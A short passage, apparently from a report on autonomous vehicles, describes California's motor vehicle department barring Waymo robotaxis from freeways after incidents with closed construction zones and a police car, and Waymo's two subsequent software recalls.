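California's motor vehicle department acted faster in another case that month, when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days after the ban, Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). It was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. Four events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the department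 considered them enough to call the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".
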